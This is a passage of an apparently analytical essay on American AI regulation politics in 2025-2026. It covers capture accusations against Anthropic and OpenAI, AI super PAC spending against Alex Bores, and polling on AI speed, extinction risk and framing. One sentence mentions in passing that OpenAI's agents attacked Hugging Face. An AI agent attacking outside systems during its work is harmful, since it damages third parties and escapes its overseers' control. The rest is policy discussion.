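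| SB 1047's "reasonable assurance", before the amendments | The size of the harm | The new state division and the courts | The division's |
| The MONITOR Act's licences | That a model needs one | The regulator | The regulator's |
| The SAFE AI Act's speed limit | That the regulator may set one | The regulator | The regulator's |

Critics can reasonably ask who would run a licensing agency and what that person thinks of AI, but they have much less reason to ask this about a 15-day reporting deadline. SB 53 leaves most of its discretion to the companies, so anyone worried about hidden motives in the bill should look first at what the companies write.

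Knowing who wants a bill also helps a legislator who has no time to study it. An unexpected supporter is a reason to read the bill more closely. But the people who enforce a law may not share the motives of the people who drafted it. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and neither Encode nor Anthropic can order him to sue.

If people object to a bill's wording because of who might apply it, they can usually ask for better wording. The bill could define "reasonable", require the regulator to publish the reasons for its decisions, or let companies appeal to a court. These changes would protect developers from a regulator who wanted to halt AI, and the public from one who was too close to the industry.

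### OpenAI's comparison with environmental review

A law can also obstruct an industry unintentionally. In August 2025, OpenAI's global affairs chief wrote to Governor Newsom that California shouldn't inadvertently create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter doesn't name SB 53, and the phrase follows a request to spare startups from heavy liability and paperwork. A month later, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) applied the comparison to SB 53 and reported that companies feared a slippery slope.

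The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) is a good warning about modest-looking laws. When Governor Ronald Reagan signed it in 1970, it seemed like a simple requirement to consider the environment before building. Albergotti blames it for long legal battles that have made it hard for California to do much of anything, including build housing.

But CEQA causes delay mainly because a public agency has to review a project before approving it, and opponents can then sue to overturn the approval. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't need the state's approval to train or release a model, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The comparison would be much better if legislators later required a licence and let any resident challenge licences in court.

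OpenAI proposed instead that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. That would have reduced duplication. It would also have let OpenAI comply through steps it had already taken or announced, because it had just said it would sign the EU code and was already working with the federal testing centre.

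### Sacks against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

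A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption for smaller companies, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

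The exemption is strong evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. A company trying to crush startups wouldn't ask legislators to exempt them. SB 53 mostly burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors, several of which are richer than Anthropic.

Among companies above the threshold, any fixed compliance cost still takes a larger share of revenue from the smaller ones. If complying cost each large developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million. It would have been 0.14% for Anthropic in October 2025, when its revenue was running at $7 billion a year, and about 0.015% by August 2026, when the figure was $65 billion. The real costs may be much lower, since the leading companies already wrote safety policies and ran tests.

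Capture can also happen after a law passes. The Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes it as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law it can't repeal. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and didn't approve a single new major long-distance airline in 40 years. The board could protect the existing airlines because nobody could compete with them without its permission. SB 53 gives no official that kind of power over a new AI company, but a federal licensing law would.

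Sacks's charge therefore fits some of Anthropic's 2026 proposals better than the state laws he was complaining about. When he repeated it in August 2026, he objected to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* reports Sacks's prediction that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while Chinese companies carried on. A long queue would favour a company with many lawyers and an old relationship with the regulator over a newcomer. Kahn replies that San Francisco heavily regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he accepts that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

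Amodei told Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. The hardest case for him is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quartz (2026) reported in July that he denied ever wanting to protect AI companies from competition. He wanted to test all sufficiently capable models, restrict chip exports to authoritarian governments, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

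A crackdown on distillation would directly help Anthropic, which accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of copying its models this way. The policy might also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, so Anthropic's support for it doesn't show which aim the company cares about more.

### Did the companies invent the fear?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the stories about corporate motives are clearly false. He begins with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent.

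He also lists people who gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026. These cases show that some insiders are sincere, but people who resign to warn the public are bound to be more worried than average, so the survey is better evidence of what experts in general think.

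The timing also makes it less likely that the fear was invented. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about an arms race between companies and hoped they could cooperate. His 2026 proposals for pacing look much like a continuation of those views.

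Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Anthropic made up the danger to win regulation, but it doesn't show that the company's proposals are good for anyone else. A chief executive can sincerely fear extinction, and the policies he thinks necessary can still suit his company, perhaps without his noticing.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes what the companies stood to gain from their warnings that September. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look like careful market leaders. By warning early, they could also help set their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as the military use of AI. These benefits are plausible, but the companies would gain them whether or not the warnings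 were true.

### How the companies lobbied

None of the major AI companies had supported SB 1047 when Lovely wrote in August 2024, though it was a good opportunity if they wanted strict rules to keep out rivals. Google and Meta opposed it strongly, and OpenAI said the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic offered to support it if legislators made extensive changes. The most important change would have removed much of the enforcement before any harm occurred and instead made developers liable after a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short. Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions but hesitated over that one.

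The pattern continued with later bills. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the talks that led to RAISE losing its audits. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law that safety advocates found far too weak. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) called the draft "a bad joke" as a safeguard against the disasters Anthropic itself predicts.

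Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, means something different by regulatory capture than Sacks does. Sacks thinks the companies want regulation so heavy that only they can bear it. Critics on the left worry that the companies will get regulation so light that it changes little. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but warns against leaving them to Anthropic and OpenAI. The lobbying record fits the left's version much better, because companies have repeatedly asked for fewer duties, lower penalties and more control over their own safety plans.

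OpenAI's request in August 2026 for California to toughen SB 53 looks like an exception. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. Kimura thought compulsory monitoring during training could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

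SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so legislators would have to extend the new rules to smaller developers before the rules could protect OpenAI from their competition, as Kimura argues. OpenAI also has a simpler reason to want its large rivals to follow the same rules: it has already paid for the safeguards, and they may not have. Holding large companies to the same rules would benefit the public too, since a careful company is at a disadvantage if its rivals can skip the expense. Kimura thought that the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

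### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two sides' most expensive fight was over a single seat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Public First, a rival network, followed a few months later.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
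| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states' | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Prominent known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Arm that needn't name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
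| Spending on Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

The spending figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, slightly less than Stan's figures imply.

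In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. It accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the country's AI industry, TechCrunch reported. The accusation is close to the hidden-agenda charge, but it's hard to reconcile with the group's later behaviour. Leading the Future accepted the weaker version of RAISE that became law, then kept spending millions against Bores, the bill's author, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

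Bores had been fairly open about what he wanted. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) described his campaign's AI plan in February. The plan called for independent safety testing of powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, work with allies to prevent an arms race, and taxes on large AI companies to pay people a dividend. None of these measures would pause AI development, though independent testing would go further than RAISE. Some of his supporters were just as open about their larger fears. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on an effective altruism forum, backed him partly because AI companies were building technologies that "pose existential threats".

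Leading the Future was less open with voters. Its first advertisement, in December, attacked Bores's support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The second, about immigration, said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) while working at Palantir, a data company. City & State (2026) reported that his campaign sent a legal letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory. Bores says he left Palantir because of its immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, who helps fund Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir.

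So a group that opposed Bores over AI asked left-leaning voters to reject him over deportations. By the standard critics apply to AI safety advocates, this was a hidden agenda, and a clearer one than anything in SB 1047.

Leading the Future replied that Bores was the one who had been bought. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Much of this was accurate. Anthropic was Public First's biggest disclosed backer, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more.

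But the order of events doesn't fit the claim that Public First's money bought Bores's support for RAISE. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before either network existed, and Public First began spending on the race after Leading the Future had attacked Bores. The money might still have influenced how Bores voted in Congress, as large donations to any politician might.

Critics can fairly object to Public First's secrecy about its donors. Brad Carson, the former congressman who leads it, said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that Anthropic was the nonprofit arm's only disclosed donor. Voters therefore can't check whether the other donors want disclosure laws, a pause or something else. This is awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency,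 though Leading the Future also has an arm that doesn't disclose its donors.

Sledge reported that Anthropic specified its money couldn't go towards elections. That condition has limited effect on a group with other donations, because the group can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of the other donations on campaigns.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that neither network could claim much of a victory, because Lasher had supported RAISE and promised to pursue the same AI agenda. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also gave $10 million to help Lasher, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack advertisements worked.

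Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect an attack if they promote AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First wants to promise those politicians help. The threat didn't visibly deter members of Congress. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, and members proposed stricter bills that autumn.

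### "Common sense", "light touch" and support in principle

Supporters of moderate bills often call them common-sense regulation. Larsen used the phrase to explain his donation, and prominent scientists who endorsed SB 1047 asked for "common-sense precautions". A legislator can't tell from the phrase what a company would have to do or what would happen if it refused. It is also an odd phrase to pair with a fear of human extinction, which most people don't consider an everyday matter.

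When OpenAI criticised SB 1047, Wiener replied in a public statement, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, that the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", namely test their models for catastrophic risk. This was true of the testing, but it omitted that SB 1047 would have added legal liability to promises companies could otherwise abandon, and would have required them to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic similarly said that SB 53 would formalise what leading companies already did, which was more accurate because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework.

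The phrases "light touch" and "national framework" need the same check. NOTUS calls the second an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, and in 2025 it often was. The plan that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 began as a ten-year block on state AI laws, and Amodei objected that it offered no federal alternative. A national framework with audits and penalties would be a real compromise, but one that imposes no duties would just be deregulation.

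The argument that Washington will deal with the problem has a poor record. In 2024 TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047 partly because the federal government was already working on AI safety. The main source of the planned federal standards was President Biden's executive order, which Republicans had promised to repeal and Trump repealed in January 2025.

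The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it was defending "little tech" against SB 1047, but the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. The firm had invested in OpenAI, and its co-founder Andreessen sat on Meta's board. The more serious objection was that small companies could suffer if the bill made large developers less willing to release open models. Wiener amended the shutdown rule to make clear that it didn't apply to open models outside their developer's control.

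OpenAI's record is the best test of a company's claim to favour regulation in principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called in September for compulsory national safety rules and said OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and RAISE. He didn't mention that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, or that its president was helping to fund the campaign against RAISE's author. Five days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry regulate itself.

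OpenAI may have changed its mind after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Ball did about the risks after seeing o1. Lehane says recent progress led the company to reconsider some bills it hadn't endorsed before. He also announced support for four California bills that still needed Newsom's signature, including one on standards for AI auditors. Endorsing them carried some risk of annoying allies, because the governor could still have cited the industry's objections as a reason for a veto. OpenAI risked very little by praising SB 53 a year after it became law.

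## What does the public support, and does the framing change it?

A legislator who fears attack ads from an AI super PAC may still vote for an AI law if enough constituents want it. Most Americans want rules for AI and think the technology is moving too fast. Support tends to fall as proposals get stricter, although some strict proposals still have majority support. It is much less clear that many people choose candidates based on their positions on AI.

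### Speed and survival

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% called the pace "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press).

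Other pollsters get similar numbers. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said so, even though 16% chose "not sure". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with different question wording. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

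People who answer "too fast" may want very different laws. Someone who wants yearly audits and someone who wants to close every frontier lab would both choose that answer. Transformer's December 2026 poll, reported by Hashim and colleagues, has the same ambiguity. It found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, which a president could do by signing Amodei's 60-day waiting period into law or by negotiating MIRI's treaty.

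In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38% of those who answered were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, which is a fair reading if "a risk" can be very small. The words "could potentially" cover even unlikely outcomes, and a person who put the chance at 1% could sensibly be very concerned. The result shows that most people no longer find the idea absurd, but it doesn't show what they want legislators to do about it.

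### What stays the same across wordings

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. He used only surveys that recruited people at random and left out polls from web panels that anyone can join, which can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

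In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Another 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

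A campaigner could therefore quote a good survey to claim that only 9% of Americans like AI, and an AI company could do the same to claim that a third of them do. Changes over time are more informative when one pollster keeps the same answer options. In Pew's surveys, about twice as many people were concerned as excited in 2021.

### Testing, a pause and a ban

Pollsters seldom ask the same people about every step from disclosure to a ban, so a comparison has to draw on several surveys:

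- Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

- In February 2025 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked about compulsory safety measures combined with approval by a government board before release. The results are in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

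- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, asked about advanced AI in general and about superhuman AI.

- The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports the answers.

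- Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) gave people a short argument for each side and asked which they agreed with.

| Position | Survey | Support | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 80% | 9% for speed, 11% unsure |
| Compulsory safety measures and approval before release | Transformer | 73% | 7% for no regulation, 20% unsure |
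| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Future of Life Institute | Nearly 75% | |
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute | Just under 67% | |
| Opposed to companies building superintelligent AI | Mousicos | 58% | |
| Slow AI development down | Verasight | 47% | 24% for speeding up, 29% neither |

The surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The broad pattern is still plausible, with more people supporting rules that let development continue (about three-quarters or more) than supporting slowing down or not building superintelligence (about half to two-thirds).

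Several of these answers are hard to match to a bill. Approval before release is a licensing system, which no American state has, so the public's idea of ordinary regulation may be stricter than the laws supporters call moderate. Conversely, a voter who opposes companies building superintelligence may not want to imprison engineers for 20 years, or may prefer that a government laboratory build it. The Future of Life Institute's question about superhuman AI also groups people who would allow it after proof of safety with those who would never allow it.

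The AI Policy Institute also found that people would rather ban AI development than have no regulation. That question offered only the two extremes, and 73% had already chosen something in between.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption of state AI laws, based on three surveys of voters in 2025. The institute later signed the September 2026 letter against weak preemption, so it has a position in that dispute.

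### Differences between the parties

The parties are closest when the question is about safety rules and furthest apart when it is about how serious the danger is.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety matters more than innovation | Web panel, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
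| Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The web panel's results come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters. The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

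The partisan gap on speed may be new. In a YouGov (2026) poll taken around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, Trump had called fears of AI a hoax and rejected a slowdown, and Republican voters may have followed him. But the two polls used different panels, which could explain part of the change. A pollster could settle this by repeating its own question.

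If Republicans are starting to see a slowdown as a Democratic cause, campaigners for a pause stand to lose more support than campaigners for audits. Large majorities of Republicans still back safety rules, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that most people in each party think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI.

### Why support may not turn into votes

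A politician gains little from a popular position if its supporters vote on other issues. Suppose 70% of voters favour an AI bill and 30% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents would switch their vote over it, a politician who backs the bill gains 1.4% of voters and loses 1.8%.

AI seems to have been this kind of issue for most of 2026. In the spring, campaigns were still talking more about the economy and immigration than about AI, and experts said AI was not among the first things voters brought up, according to AI Directory's summary of a report in The Verge.

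*Trump and AI* reports that 73% of Republicans chose safety when asked what mattered most on AI. Only 28% thought that Trump put safety first, and 42% thought he put innovation first. Yet just 18% disapproved of his AI policy, with 40% approving and 42% unsure. Evidently, many Republicans who want safety to come first don't think Trump puts it first, but don't disapprove of his AI policy either.

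Many adults also report limited knowledge of AI. In March 2026, 34% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" about it and 19% said "hardly anything", almost the same as a year earlier. People who know little about a subject can still have sensible preferences about it, but a good advertisement is more likely to change their minds.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. If 20% of the sample would have agreed with any statement, the other 46 points came from the remaining 80%, so about 58% of that group wanted a slowdown. That would still be a majority, but a smaller one. A pollster can check for this by asking half the sample whether they agree with the opposite statement.

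Other questions are worded so that one answer is hard to refuse. Public Citizen's memo also reports that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large", which attaches a reason to the position. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters want presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question combines two issues, so someone who cared only about jobs would say yes.

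Most questions also leave out a policy's downsides. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an exception, a Politico poll on data centres. With no cost mentioned, 37% supported building a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A pause would also have downsides, such as slower medical research and lower returns on pension funds that hold technology shares. If voters respond to those as they did to $5 a month, the majorities for strict measures could disappear quickly in a real campaign. Gallup's question does include one downside, slower development, and 80% still chose the rules, but people who already think AI is moving too fast may not see that as a downside.

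People can want AI regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. This distrust is a bigger problem for a ban than for a disclosure law, because a ban needs a powerful agency to enforce it.

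### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and colleagues complained in 2023 that fearmongering had overshadowed the sensible parts of the letter calling for a pause, and Sarah Shoker made a similar complaint in 2026. If they are right, campaigners who warn of extinction make it harder to pass laws about discrimination, surveillance or military AI.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025 in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about each kind of harm.

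The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

This is strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. It doesn't settle whether institutions face that tradeoff. Newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees hold a limited number of hearings, so a story about superintelligence could displace one about biased hiring software even if every reader cares about both. Testing this would require studying news coverage, legislative calendars or grants. The experiment also measured reactions to only a few headlines, whereas Gebru and colleagues were objecting to years of publicity.

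Warnings about catastrophe make people more worried about it, at least for a few minutes, which is encouraging for campaigners such as Soares. But a campaign that mentions only extinction leaves out the harms that most people worry about more.

### Which reasons persuade people?

Supporters of the same audit bill might defend it as protection against extinction, foreign enemies, chatbots that harm children, or unemployment. A researcher could compare these reasons by giving each one to a randomly chosen group, giving a fifth group no reason, and asking everyone about the bill. If about 70% of people supported the bill without being given a reason, reliably detecting a five-point difference would require around 1,250 people per group, or more than 6,000 in total. Nobody seems to have published a test of all four reasons on AI regulation.

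Ordinary polls give some hints about the effect of framing. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. But security can appeal more when it is worded differently. In AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 69% of voters in toss-up House districts gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of enemies. This may be because "competing with China" sounds like a reason to go faster, while "enemies" sounds like a reason to be careful.

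A campaigner can learn from these answers which goals are popular, but not which arguments change minds. Almost everyone may already accept that children need protection, so repeating it might not add any support for an audit bill. It could also mislead people about what the bill would do, as the advertising for Bores's RAISE Act did by talking about chatbots and teenagers.

Wording can matter as much as the reason given. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, rather than go fast and accept mistakes. Verasight described both options more favourably, citing safety for slowing down and better lives and richer economies for speeding up, and 47% chose slowing down. The polls were more than a year apart and Verasight also let people choose neither side, so wording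 probably explains only part of the 30-point difference. Even in Verasight's poll, about twice as many people wanted to slow down as wanted to speed up.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and will take over in January. Their voters are more worried about AI than Republicans are, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. These findings alone don't show that AI helped the Democrats win.

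The polls give little support for that. Asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% of adults named the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, well within the margin of error. Another 39% trusted neither, so voters angry about AI had no obvious party to reward. *Trump and AI* also found that 61% of likely voters disapproved of Trump's performance overall, which gave Democrats reasons besides AI to expect a good result.

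Ortutay and Sanders noted in October that data centres featured in major races. But the Politico poll suggests that many people oppose data centres because of their electricity bills. A win for a candidate who opposed a data centre is therefore weak evidence that voters support model audits, and even weaker evidence that they support a ban on superintelligence.

Spending by AI super PACs doesn't isolate the effect of AI as an issue either, because many of their ads were about other topics, such as one that attacked Bores over immigration. They lost the general-election race where they spent the most, which at least suggests that a candidate can win despite the industry's opposition or lose despite its support.

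Better evidence would come from surveys that asked people, soon after voting, which issues had decided their vote, or from comparing similar districts where only one candidate had campaigned on AI. A contest between two candidates with opposite positions would be even more useful. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, likely Democratic presidential candidates mostly avoided saying directly whether they backed Sanders's pause. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by December the front-runners in both parties had drawn clear dividing lines on AI. The presidential race may therefore offer the test that the midterms did not.
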